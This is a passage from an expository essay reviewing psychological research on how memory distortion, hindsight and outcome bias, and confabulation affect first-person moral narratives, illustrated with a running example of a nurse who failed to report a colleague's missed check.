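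People whom the researchers had forced to give less than they thought fair also remembered giving more than they had, though the error was smaller than among people who had chosen freely. But the instructions had not convinced everyone that they bore no responsibility. The error was close to zero (*d* = 0.05) among the 138 who said they were not responsible at all, and larger (*d* = 0.50) among the 79 who felt at least somewhat responsible. This fits the idea that people misremember to protect their self-image, but it is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment because participants' own answers determined which group they were in. People who feel responsible for a number that a computer gave them may be unusual in other ways, as Carlson and colleagues acknowledge.

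These experiments are good evidence that the motive exists, but weak evidence of how much it distorts an ordinary moral story. The stakes were tiny (10 to 30 US cents per division in the online experiments), nobody else saw the choices, and the memory test came soon afterwards. The errors were small, and in the third experiment 79 of the 143 violators remembered their average exactly. Over two years, the distortion might grow as the details fade, or shrink if the event was serious enough to be memorable.

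Some participants may also have known the truth and given up part of their bonus to look better. Carlson and colleagues think this unlikely, since the choices were anonymous and participants knew that the researchers could check their answers.

In three of the experiments, people who made larger errors tended to be less confident (correlations between −0.55 and −0.64). It may therefore be worth asking people how sure they are of their accounts, but only soon after the choice, because confidence was a poor indicator of accuracy in the ten-year September 11 survey.

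### When forgetting serves as an excuse

Galeotti, Saucet and Villeval (2020) studied outright cheating over a longer delay in *Unethical amnesia responds more to instrumental than to hedonic motives*. Participants played 20 rounds of an online game. In each round they silently picked one of six empty squares on a wheel. The program then filled the squares with the numbers 1 to 6, and participants reported the number in their square. Higher numbers paid more, and nobody could tell whether any given report was a lie. The researchers classed about 27 per cent of participants as dishonest because their reports were too high to be plausible luck.

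Three weeks later, participants earned money for accurately recalling how often they had reported each number. Before the memory test, one group learned that they could later give up part of their earnings, and that they should do so if they had inflated their numbers. The other group learned that they would not have this option. Everyone who had cheated might want to forget it to feel honest, but only people in the first group could also use forgetting as an excuse to keep the money.

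Members of a control group could not cheat, but some had to remember similarly high numbers. These members recalled their average as 0.29 points lower than it had been. This error can't be self-serving, and probably arises because people who are unsure guess that the numbers were more evenly spread. Excluding the few who had reported a six every time, cheats without the option to repay made the same average error, 0.29. Cheats with the option made an average error of 0.54.

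Galeotti and colleagues conclude that wanting to feel honest is not enough to make people forget. In a follow-up with 1,005 people, who recalled their reports the same day, self-image again had no effect. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Carlson and colleagues, whose violators had nothing to gain from misremembering except a better opinion of themselves.

The two teams may disagree because they looked at different groups. Galeotti and colleagues sorted people by how suspicious their numbers were, while Carlson and colleagues sorted them by whether they had broken a standard of their own. Some of the cheats may have seen nothing wrong with inflating a number in an online game, and so had no guilt to relieve. The disagreement is unresolved, and it would be unwise to assume that self-image distorts every account of wrongdoing.

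For moral narratives, the result about excuses may be the more important one. A person who asks an internet forum who was at fault is often still in the dispute and may owe someone an apology or money. Remembering their own conduct more kindly helps them avoid that obligation. A participant in a values interview who describes something from college usually has no such obligation to avoid.

### Do memories of bad deeds fade?

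In *Memories of unethical actions become obfuscated over time* (2016), Maryam Kouchaki and Francesca Gino concluded from nine studies that people develop "unethical amnesia", in which memories of their own misdeeds become less clear and vivid than other memories. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Memories of Unethical Actions Fade Faster*, Kouchaki and Gino thought this amnesia relieves people's distress and protects their self-image, but also makes them more likely to cheat again.

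The word "amnesia" overstates what the nine studies measured. In eight of them, participants reported how clear or vivid a memory felt, and a memory can feel dim but be correct. Only Study 5 tested accuracy, and it used an imagined act. Its 88 participants read a first-person story about a chemistry student who takes a cheat sheet into an exam and either uses it or resists. A week later they answered 18 true-or-false questions. Those who had imagined resisting got 15.2 right on average, and those who had imagined cheating got 14.4, a difference that was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

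Psychologists at Duke University then repeated the test with 228 people and found the opposite pattern, with people who imagined cheating scoring slightly better. In a second attempt with 232 people, they found no significant difference, even among those who thought cheating was wrong and found the story easy to imagine. They also found no significant difference with a new story about a driver who hits a parked car and either leaves a note or drives off. Carlson and colleagues cite this failed replication alongside the original study.

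Each side asked about details that both versions of the story shared, such as the colour of the paper and the student's degree subject. A person could answer all of these questions correctly and still misremember whether they had cheated, or how badly, so neither side tested quite what matters for moral narratives.

The 2016 paper also needs care because of one of its two authors. Gino, then a professor at Harvard Business School, faced accusations in 2021 of fabricating data in at least four studies, which she denies. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, and a federal judge dismissed all eight of her claims against the university in November 2026 (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). She has since asked the judge to reconsider one of the claims (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court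 to Reconsider Ruling*). Journals have retracted the four papers at the centre of the case, which date from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020 and do not include the 2016 paper on fading memories.

Many Co-Authors, a project in which Gino's collaborators record where the data in their joint papers came from, has an entry for the 2016 paper. In it, Kouchaki states that she never had the raw data for three of the nine studies (6, 7a and 7b) and that Gino was involved in collecting it. Those three studies are best set aside. According to the same entry, Gino did not help collect the data for Study 5, so the reason to doubt that study is the failed replication, not the accusations.

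The remaining five studies suggest that memories of minor misdeeds feel dimmer, but memories of serious offences seem to be different. Evans, Ehlers and colleagues (2007) interviewed 105 convicted offenders, about half of whom had unwanted, repetitive and very vivid memories of their crimes. Lying about an act does not seem to erase the memory of it either. In *Can false denials turn fact into fiction?*, people who repeatedly denied something they had done still remembered doing it, although the experiment was small and tested them without a delay. So a teller who leaves out the worst part of a story has probably not forgotten it, and a good interviewer might still get them to tell it.

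### The victim's version

People who were wronged may shade their stories, as wrongdoers do. Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman (1990), in *Victim and Perpetrator Accounts of Interpersonal Conflict*, collected people's accounts of a time when they had made somebody angry and of a time when somebody had angered them. People tended to present what they had done as understandable and the matter as closed, but when they were the ones angered, they tended to present the other person's behaviour as senseless and its effects as lasting.

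The difference between victims' and perpetrators' accounts can't show which group distorted events, because no one had a record of the real incidents. Victims may have been accurate and perpetrators evasive, or perpetrators may have been more accurate. People may also have chosen worse incidents when they wrote as victims.

In *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories*, Stillwell and Baumeister (1997) wrote the incident themselves so that they could compare each retelling with the original. Participants read the story while identifying with either its victim or its perpetrator, then retold it in their own words. A control group had no role. Across three studies, victims and perpetrators distorted the story about equally, and both distorted it more than the control group did. The overall pattern was the same in a study where participants retold the story a second time three to five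 days later, and in another where the researchers told some of them to be as accurate as possible.

Mostly, people left out facts that did not suit their role as perpetrator or victim. Perpetrators dropped details that made the offence look serious or made them look responsible, and embellished their excuses and their own kind acts. Victims emphasized how serious the offence was and played down anything good the perpetrator had done.

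These participants had done nothing wrong and suffered no harm, yet being assigned a role was enough to bias their stories. This makes it less likely that only people with guilty consciences show the bias. It also means that a developer can't correct a dataset of wrongdoers' accounts by treating victims' accounts as the truth. Collecting both versions of the same incident helps, mainly because each side is likely to mention what the other leaves out, but the truth isn't necessarily halfway between them.

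Whether people commit or suffer an act also affects how bad it seems to them in the first place. Hess, Cossette and Hareli (2016), in *I and My Friends are Good People*, asked 212 people to imagine either committing a small act of rudeness, such as cutting off another car at a motorway exit, or suffering one from a stranger. Those who imagined committing it judged it less rude (*d* = 0.39) and were more likely to attribute it to something temporary.

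People who imagined being the victim and people who imagined being the offender both gave the more flattering answer about their own behaviour, even when it did not favour their side. The victims expected to feel less hurt than the offenders thought a victim would, and rated themselves more likely to forgive. The offenders thought they would probably apologise, while the victims doubted that they would get an apology. A victim who wants to seem generous may therefore understate the harm, which is the opposite of what Stillwell and Baumeister found.

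In a second study, Hess and colleagues replaced the stranger with a friend who takes a long phone call during a serious conversation or cancels dinner for a better invitation. This time, offenders and victims rated the act as about equally rude, although offenders still blamed circumstances more. Participants only imagined these events, so the study tells us more about how people judge and explain wrongdoing than about how they remember it. Still, it suggests that a person telling such a story may sound fair-minded by calling their own act rude, yet still blame the situation for much of it.

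### Wrongs from long ago

In *Investigating Moral Events*, Escobedo (2009) collected the closest thing psychology has to a dataset of first-person moral narratives. A hundred adults, chosen to represent the population of California, told her 758 memories of moral events in their lives. Some memories were of good deeds. Most of the memories of bad deeds involved lying, stealing or hurting another person. Participants of all ages placed the good events closer to the present than the bad ones.

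This could happen in at least three ways. People may misdate events, placing the bad ones further in the past. They may date events correctly but prefer to talk about old wrongs and recent kindnesses. Or they may really behave better as they get older, although we would then expect the pattern to depend on age. Escobedo's data can't distinguish these explanations without records of the events. The distinction matters because a misdated event is an error in the event report. If people instead choose which memories to tell, every account might be accurate while the collection still makes them look reformed.

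People also find it easier to disown a wrong as time passes. Carlson and colleagues note that people distance themselves from past misdeeds by attributing them to having been a "different person" at the time. The Duke psychologists had earlier found that people judge their own lies and the hurt they caused as less wrong than what others did to them. Readers will probably also judge more gently if they learn that the teller was nineteen, so an incorrect date can change their judgment.

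Disowning the past might, however, make people's accounts of what they did more accurate. In the experiments on dividing money, the error disappeared among people who did not feel responsible for the amount they had sent. Someone who thinks "I was a different person then" may be able to admit the facts because they no longer feel to blame. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. If it is true, confessions of old wrongdoing could be more accurate about what the person did than confessions of recent wrongdoing, even though the person has forgotten more.

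The moral memories that come to mind most easily are flattering. *Morality across time* (Messina, Cardenas-Egúsquiza and Berntsen, 2026) describes earlier studies in which about a quarter of the memories people produced in response to cue words had moral content. Among these, the most common were memories of doing something right, such as handing in a lost wallet. This may be partly accurate, since most people probably do more small kindnesses than small wrongs. In their own studies, Messina and colleagues found that people imagined themselves doing right in the future even more often than they remembered doing right in the past. Asking people what they would do instead of what they did is therefore unlikely to give a more honest picture.

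### What the nurse is likely to get wrong

In the experiments on dividing money, people misremembered how much they had given. If the nurse makes the same kind of mistake, she is likely to get matters of degree wrong, such as how clearly she saw the missed check, how long she hesitated, or whether she said something to her colleague that could pass for a warning. The ward log might confirm the missed check, but it wouldn't settle any of these details. None of these findings suggests that she will come to remember reporting her colleague.

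When a nurse doesn't report a missed check, how much her memory of it shifts may depend on what she expects of herself. If she believes that a nurse must always report a missed check, she broke her own rule and has a reason to soften the memory. A nurse who believes in settling such things privately could do the same and have no such reason. So the more conscientious of two people may give the less accurate account of the same conduct.

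Many people who ask a forum whether they were in the wrong presumably suspect that they broke a standard they hold. They resemble the violators more than they resemble participants in general, so 0.30 to 0.54 is a better first guess at the size of their error than 0.13 to 0.23. It is only a guess, because a result about small sums of money may not apply to quarrels and betrayals.

The nurse's role could also distort her memory in two ways. She wronged the patient, so she has a motive to remember excuses. She was also a witness to her colleague's conduct, and Carlson and colleagues suggest that people may protect themselves by remembering others as worse than they were when those others saw their conduct or could compare it with their own. The nurse could come to remember her colleague as more careless than they really were, or the ward as a place where everybody kept quiet about such things.

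Some sentences in the narrator's event report deserve more doubt than others. "I didn't report her" counts against the narrator, who had little reason to invent it. That the colleague was exhausted is also a claim about what happened, even though the narrator offers it as part of her reason, and people in the perpetrator's role tended to embellish mitigating details like this. A researcher who could check only one fact would learn more from the colleague's shift times than from confirming that no report was filed.

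## How knowing the outcome changes the account and the judgement

The nurse tells her story knowing that the patient came to harm, which she could not have known that night. This can change her account even if she has a clear conscience and a good memory.

Knowing the outcome can change the narrator's account and judgement in three ways. She may misremember what she expected, recalling a higher risk than the 11 per cent she had in mind. She may also come to think that anyone in her position could have foreseen the harm, which she can do without recalling her own expectation. Both are forms of *hindsight bias*, people's tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once they know it than it seemed beforehand. Finally, she may show *outcome bias* by judging her choice by its result instead of by what she could have known when she made it.

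### What the nurse should learn from the harm

Changing one's mind about a risk after seeing what happened is often reasonable. Suppose that the nurse did not know how dangerous her ward was. On a high-risk ward, a missed check leads to harm 20 per cent of the time, and on a low-risk ward 2 per cent of the time. She thought the two equally likely, so her estimate was the average:

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%

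Then the patient comes to harm. Harm is ten times as common on high-risk wards, so she should now think that hers is probably one of them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the probability that it is:

(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.91

Her estimate of the risk from the next missed check should therefore be:

0.91 × 20% + 0.09 × 2% ≈ 18%

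If the patient had been unharmed, the same calculation would have lowered her estimate slightly, to about 10 per cent.

So someone who first put the risk at 11 per cent can sensibly conclude "I now think the risk was about 18 per cent", but saying "I thought it was 18 per cent then" is hindsight bias. The size of the bias is the recalled probability minus the original one, here 18 − 11 = 7 percentage points. Fischhoff and Beyth draw the same distinction with an urn that holds an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two red and two blue draws, a blue fifth draw justifies raising the probability of blue above 50 per cent. But they suspected that in real life such increases often reflect a "knew it all along" attitude.

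The error may even be a by-product of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes earlier work in which people made estimates and then learned some of the true values. Afterwards they remembered their estimates as closer to the truth than they had been, and they also made better estimates for new items. If the nurse has learned something from the harm, she may be more likely to misreport what she used to believe.

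### How far expectations shift

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff designed the standard test in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). He gave students in Israel a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the description. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the real one. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

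Students who did not know the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 34 per cent on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57 per cent. Those who read that the Gurkhas had won put the probability of a Gurkha victory at 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among those who did not know the outcome. Telling students that an outcome had happened raised their estimate of its probability in all 24 comparisons across the events, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

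Fischhoff acknowledged that some of that increase could be legitimate updating. In a second experiment, he therefore asked students who had read an outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average, which was not a significant improvement.

Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results, so the size of the bias in this kind of test is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, found a medium-sized effect (*d* = 0.60) in 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and those who did not. Pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect (*d* = 0.12).

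The nurse's situation is closer to a different test, in which people state an expectation, learn the outcome and then try to recall what they expected. Fischhoff describes one that began just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. People gave probabilities for events such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall those probabilities. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed had not.

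### "I didn't see it coming"

After learning an outcome, people can remember their expectation as closer to it than it was, even as the outcome comes to seem less foreseeable. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, Groß and Bayen (2021) asked 46 younger and 45 older adults to imagine themselves in 16 everyday situations. Participants rated how well they expected each situation to turn out, from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive), and to what extent they knew what would happen. Ten to fifteen minutes later, they heard each situation again with a good or bad ending. They then recalled their expectation and rated to what extent they had known what would happen.

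Their recalled expectations moved 7.2 points towards the ending. But their ratings of foreseeability fell by 12.6 points, and they thought the endings were less inevitable than before.

The two results are compatible. Suppose someone expects a dental appointment to go well and rates it 75. It goes badly, and they later recall a rating of 68. They remember being less optimistic than they were, but 68 is still optimistic, so they can also truthfully say that the bad news surprised them.

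Perceived foreseeability fell further after bad endings than after good ones. People may have been protecting themselves from blame, but Groß and Bayen also suggest a simpler explanation, that their participants were optimists and the bad endings surprised them. The participants had only imagined the events, so they had little to feel guilty about.

Other people err in the opposite direction. In *Hindsight bias in depression*, participants with more symptoms of depression judged bad outcomes, but not good ones, to be more foreseeable and more inevitable in hindsight. Two nurses who held the same belief on the same night might therefore disagree about whether anyone could have predicted the harm, with one excusing herself and the other blaming herself unfairly. In a large collection of accounts, these errors about foreseeability might partly cancel out. Errors in recalled expectations are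 less likely to cancel out, because people tend to remember their expectations as closer to what happened. Groß and Bayen found that this shift was larger among the older adults, particularly after bad endings, so the size of the error in a dataset will also depend on who contributed to it.

A teller's claim that they "never saw it coming" is weak evidence that hindsight has not affected the account, because the participants who found the endings less foreseeable also misremembered their expectations.

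### Setting the outcome aside

In his review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about hindsight bias does not discernibly reduce it, although helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might.

Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found that removing the outcome from the page did help, at least for a while. Their 90 participants read scenarios with two possible outcomes. In one, researchers treat a hurricane with a chemical that could make it stronger or weaker. Each participant judged one scenario with the outcome on the page, while trying to ignore it, and then immediately judged it again with the outcome removed. They judged another scenario in the reverse order. Two weeks later, 64 of them judged both scenarios again with no outcome shown.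 The table gives the average probability they assigned to the outcome that had occurred.

| Order | First answer | Second answer | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome shown, then removed | 58.9% | 49.2% | 54.2% |
| No outcome, then outcome shown | 49.8% | 62.8% | 63.2% |

When the page no longer showed the outcome, people's estimates dropped to the level of those who had never seen it, even though they had read it minutes before. Salmen and colleagues argue that people can set an outcome aside, but that an experimenter who shows it to them seems to be signalling that it matters. Asking them to ignore it may only draw more attention to it.

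Two weeks later, participants whose last estimate had been biased roughly repeated it. Those whose last estimate had been unbiased still gave lower answers, though these had risen by five points. Participants who said they remembered their earlier answers exactly showed the most bias.

The nurse has known her outcome for two years, so she may find it much harder to set aside than a hurricane she has just read about. Still, the order of questions in an interview could matter. If an interviewer opens with the injured patient and then asks what the nurse expected, her answer is likely to be too high, and she may repeat it in later tellings. Asking about the start of the shift first, before anyone mentions the harm, might get a better answer. (A note of her expectation made before the outcome would avoid the problem.)

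### The same choice with a different ending

Outcome bias can occur even when nobody misremembers anything. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to people, along with their outcomes, and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each decision. The raters understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, but they still rated decisions more favourably when the results were good. One of these experiments had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

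Philosophers call the moral version of this the problem of *moral luck*. It seems people should answer only for what they control, yet we appear to blame a careless driver who kills a child more than an equally careless one who gets home safely. Kneer and Machery argue in *No luck for moral luck* that most people do not really think the driver who kills the child deserves more blame.

In their main story, a mother leaves her two-year-old beside a bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version the mother, Anna, returns to find her son drowned, and in the other, Beth returns to find hers standing where she left him. Among people who read only one version, those who read about Anna judged the act more wrong than those who read about Beth (*d* = 0.44). When other people read both versions and rated both mothers, the effect shrank to 0.16, and 89 per cent rated the two acts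 as equally wrong. Of this group, 87 per cent rated the mothers equally for blame, but only 64 per cent did so for punishment.

A further experiment with 566 people helps to explain the results for single stories. People who read about Anna put the probability of an accident at 59 per cent on average, compared with 47 per cent for Beth. They were no more likely to think Anna had known about the danger, but they were more likely to think she should have. They seem to have reasoned that because the accident was likely, Anna should have realised it might happen, which made leaving the room worse.

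People who see both stories side by side probably feel pressure to give identical answers, but their answers still show which standard they are willing to defend once they notice that only luck separates the two cases. Most defend equal treatment, so those who read about Anna alone seem to be breaking a rule they would accept on reflection. In ordinary life, as Kneer and Machery point out, people rarely see the other version of events, so their judgements resemble those of people who read one story.

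A second objection is that the drowning is evidence about the danger, just as the injured patient is evidence about the ward. This is correct, but it does not justify the harsher verdict, because negligence depends on what a reasonable person could have known beforehand. A reader judging the nurse's decision should therefore use the 11 per cent figure, although the 18 per cent figure is the right one for deciding how to treat the next missed check.

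If readers suspect that a teller has left something out, however, a bad outcome may be a fair clue that there were warning signs. Baron and Hershey ruled this out by making sure raters knew they had all the relevant information, but voters on AITA can't be sure that a post includes everything relevant.

### Good endings and the readers they sway

People judge an action more leniently when they know it turned out well. Fleischhut, Meder and Gigerenzer, in *Moral Hindsight* (2017), gave each of 671 people one of six dilemmas. In one, a government considers growing genetically modified corn that could prevent a famine but might cause allergies and damage ecosystems. When people did not know whether the side effects had occurred, 31 per cent judged the action impermissible. The figure was 43 per cent among those who knew they had occurred and 19 per cent among those who knew they had not.

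Estimates of the probability of side effects followed the same pattern, averaging 46, 61 and 29 per cent, even though the researchers had asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

Knowing the outcome shifted the moral judgements of the 274 participants who chose a trade-off between costs and benefits as their most important reason. The other 397 gave different reasons, such as the size of the threat. Knowing the outcome changed their probability estimates too, but did not significantly change their moral judgements. This split is less secure than the overall result because it depends on people correctly identifying their own reasons after they had made their judgement.

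If it holds, a reader who believes that a nurse must report every missed check will condemn her whatever happened to the patient. A reader who asks whether the risk was large enough to justify getting a colleague into trouble will be swayed by learning that the patient was injured. Many stories on AITA also involve little uncertainty. Someone who shuts the door on a salesman knows roughly what will follow, so the outcome is less likely to distort the verdict. The problem is greatest in stories about risk, such as a missed safety check, a drunken drive home or a secret that might come out.

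### Three attempts to correct the readers

In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people to look for ways to reduce these effects. Half of the experiments used a story about a strawberry farmer, Ms Russel, whose workers live beside a river that flooded two years ago. In previous years she paid for flood protection, but this year she thinks a flood is unlikely and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other an unexpected storm floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

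In the first experiment, readers of the second version thought that Ms Russel had less reason to expect a dry year (*d* = 0.78). They also thought her more negligent (0.61), more blameworthy (0.70) and much more deserving of punishment (1.18). In a statistical analysis, the flood appeared to increase blame by making readers think she should have expected it. Most of the effect on punishment was direct, and that effect persisted when people compared the two versions, which suggests that people really think punishment should depend on results.

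Kneer and Skoczeń then tried three remedies, and tried each again with a story about a man who speeds through a junction to test a repaired car. The table shows the size of the outcome's effect on blame (*d*).

| Remedy | Flood story | Car story | Clear reduction when pooled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.52 | |
| Readers estimate the risk before learning the ending | 0.56 | 0.68 | No |
| Readers see both possible endings, then learn which one happened | 0.48 | Not significant | Yes |
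| An expert states how likely the harm was | 0.38 | 0.40 | Yes |

When readers estimated the risk first, the ending had less effect on how much reason they later thought the person in the story had to expect harm, but this did little for blame. Showing both endings worked better. (When Kneer and Skoczeń ran the flood story again without a remedy, the effect on blame was 0.94, so the improvement to 0.48 is larger than the table suggests.)

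Giving readers the expert's figure removed the outcome's effect on their judgements of probability and negligence, but left a small effect on blame. Even so, more than half of those who read the flood story put the risk above the 5 per cent the expert had just given them.

For a dataset of moral narratives, showing voters a second ending is the most practical of the three, because expert witnesses aren't available for private quarrels. But someone would have to write the alternative ending, which might introduce its own slant.

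Professional training does not remove the need for such measures. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment in which 84 German judges assessed a criminal case with or without being told the outcome. Those who knew the outcome thought it more foreseeable and more often found the defendant negligent.

### The claims most at risk

Of the four claims in the nurse's story, her report of what she believed is the most open to distortion by knowing the outcome. Knowing that the patient came to harm gives her little reason to misremember whether she reported her colleague, and the ward's files could correct that mistake but not a mistaken memory of the 11 per cent. Her wording makes such an error even harder to see, because "I thought nothing was likely to come of it" fits 18 per cent about as well as 11. The sentence could stay the same through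 every retelling while the belief behind it changed.

Her verdict is the next most likely to be distorted by knowing the outcome, because this can happen in two ways. When she says "I should have spoken up", she may be remembering the risk as greater than it seemed at the time, or she may be judging her silence directly by the injury. Her account of her reasons is also distorted when a reason includes a belief, as in "I kept quiet because it seemed safe".

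The event report is safer, but the outcome can still affect which facts the nurse includes. The students in Fischhoff's study also rated how relevant each sentence of the description was. A sentence about British officers learning caution after sharp reverses scored 5.8 out of 7 among students who read that the British had won, and 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. In the same way, the nurse may now mention that the patient looked frail, a detail she would have left out if he had gone home well.

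Readers cannot correct for any of this, because they also know how the story ended. In Fischhoff's third experiment, students who had read an outcome guessed how students who had not read it had answered, and their guesses were on average 8.7 points too high. Readers of the nurse's story face much the same task when they ask what she could have known. They start from her recalled estimate of the risk, which may already be too high. If she recalls 18 per cent and a reader adds 9 points, the reader will judge her as if she had ignored a risk of 27 per cent.

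Adding more voters would not correct for hindsight, because they have all read the same ending. Keeping only the stories on which voters agree, as ETHICS did, would not correct for it either, because hindsight may have led nearly all of them to the same verdict.

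## Whether people can report why they made a moral choice

The nurse says she kept quiet because her colleague was exhausted and she didn't want to get her into trouble. Even if she remembered the night perfectly and had never learned how it ended, she could be wrong about why she kept quiet.

Psychologists use *confabulation* to mean a false account of one's past or reasons that the speaker believes. *Post-hoc rationalization* means constructing reasons for a choice after making it. Those reasons may happen to be correct, so someone can rationalize without confabulating. Experiments on how well people know their own reasons have had mixed results, and most involve choices with little moral weight.

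### Causes that people do not notice

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, yet nobody mentioned its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

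Experiments by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, which Nisbett and Wilson review, are closer to the nurse's case. They found that the more witnesses there were to someone's distress, the less likely each one was to help. Latané and Darley asked participants about this in every way they could think of, from subtle to blunt, and participants kept insisting that the other people had made no difference. If the nurse stayed silent partly because two other nurses had seen the missed check and said nothing, she would probably leave that out of her reasons without meaning to hide it.

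When other people read descriptions of several of these experiments and predicted what would affect behaviour, their predictions closely resembled the participants' mistaken reports. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on common beliefs about what usually causes what. On this view, people are often right about their reasons, but only when the real cause is also the obvious one.

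Suppose 100 nurses each keep quiet about a colleague's mistake, 70 out of kindness and 30 out of fear of the colleague's temper. If they all infer their reason from what usually makes a decent nurse keep quiet, all 100 will say kindness. Seventy will be right, though none of them has consulted a memory of the decision. The other 30 will all wrongly report kindness, a systematic error that leaves fear out of a dataset of the nurses' accounts.

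Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions of what would influence people turned out no better. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also accepted that people might report their reasons more accurately if alerted in advance or coached, which other researchers later tried.

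*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to sceptics, argues that they confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper may be right that she compared the stockings for sheerness and that the last pair seemed best. She doesn't know that its position made it seem best, but she couldn't have found that out by looking inward.

This defends introspection but only partly defends moral narratives. The nurse may be right that she thought about her colleague's exhaustion, yet not know that the thought would not have affected her choice if another nurse had spoken up. She would then be mistaken in saying that this thought was why she chose as she did.

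### Defending a choice they did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, they handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. On three of the fifteen choices, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

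People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at once, and at most 26 per cent counting those they later claimed to have noticed. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Johansson and colleagues called this *choice blindness*, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another and often defend the one they hadn't chosen.

Some people clearly invented their explanations, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said they liked her dark hair. Other explanations were clearly true of the original choice, as when someone praised the smile of the woman they had picked while holding a picture of a different, solemn woman. Most were too general to classify this way. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap scored them for emotion, detail and confidence, and found no difference between those that did and those that didn't.

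This result is evidence that people can't tell a real reason from a confabulated one by how convincing it sounds, but not that most reported reasons are confabulated. It therefore does not establish the radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention, on which confabulation is normal and truthful reporting is the exception that needs proof. A reader or a model can judge a moral narrative only by how it reads, and vividness and confidence may not make a stated reason more likely to be the real one.

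Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, extended the trick to moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to fill in a survey:

1. The participant rates 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). The survey covers two pages on a clipboard. A lightly glued slip on the first page carries some of the statements and hides reversed versions printed underneath.
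2. The participant folds the first page over the back of the clipboard to reach the second. The slip sticks to stronger glue there and comes off the page.
3. When the participant turns back, the first page shows the same ratings beside the reversed statements. Someone who strongly agreed that mass surveillance of email should be forbidden now seems to strongly agree that it should be permitted.
4. The researcher asks the participant to read three answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three are reversed. To avoid misunderstandings, the researcher restates each one ("so you do agree that...?").
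5. The researcher reveals the trick in stages, giving the participant several chances to say that something had seemed wrong.

Half the participants rated statements about general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as hiding immigrants whom the state had ordered to leave. The table shows the share of reversals that participants noticed. It leaves out neutral ratings because reversing a statement does not change them.

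| Statements | Noticed at once | Claimed afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | 33.8% | 10.6% | 44.4% |
| Current issues | 48.6% | 1.4% | 50.0% |

Each participant faced two reversals, and 69 per cent accepted at least one. Three raters read what participants had said without knowing their original ratings. All three agreed that 53 per cent of participants had, at least once, argued for the opposite of their original view.

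Participants missed nearly a third of the reversals even when they had given the most extreme rating possible, and those who described their moral views as strong were no better than others at noticing them. People who did notice almost never suspected a trick and assumed instead that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

That assumption suggests a more charitable view of the others. A person who sees an 8 in their own handwriting has good reason to think they meant it, and the researcher had just repeated the answer to them.

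The survey also asked for opinions, not past conduct. A slip of paper could not convince the nurse that she had reported her colleague. But if she wrongly recalls agonising for an hour, she can probably explain what she was agonising about, and that explanation will be as false as the ones people gave for the swapped faces.

### Judgements with no reason to give

People sometimes stick to a moral verdict after they run out of reasons for it. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy called this *moral dumbfounding* in an influential unpublished paper from 2000. In their best-known story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister, have sex once while travelling. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

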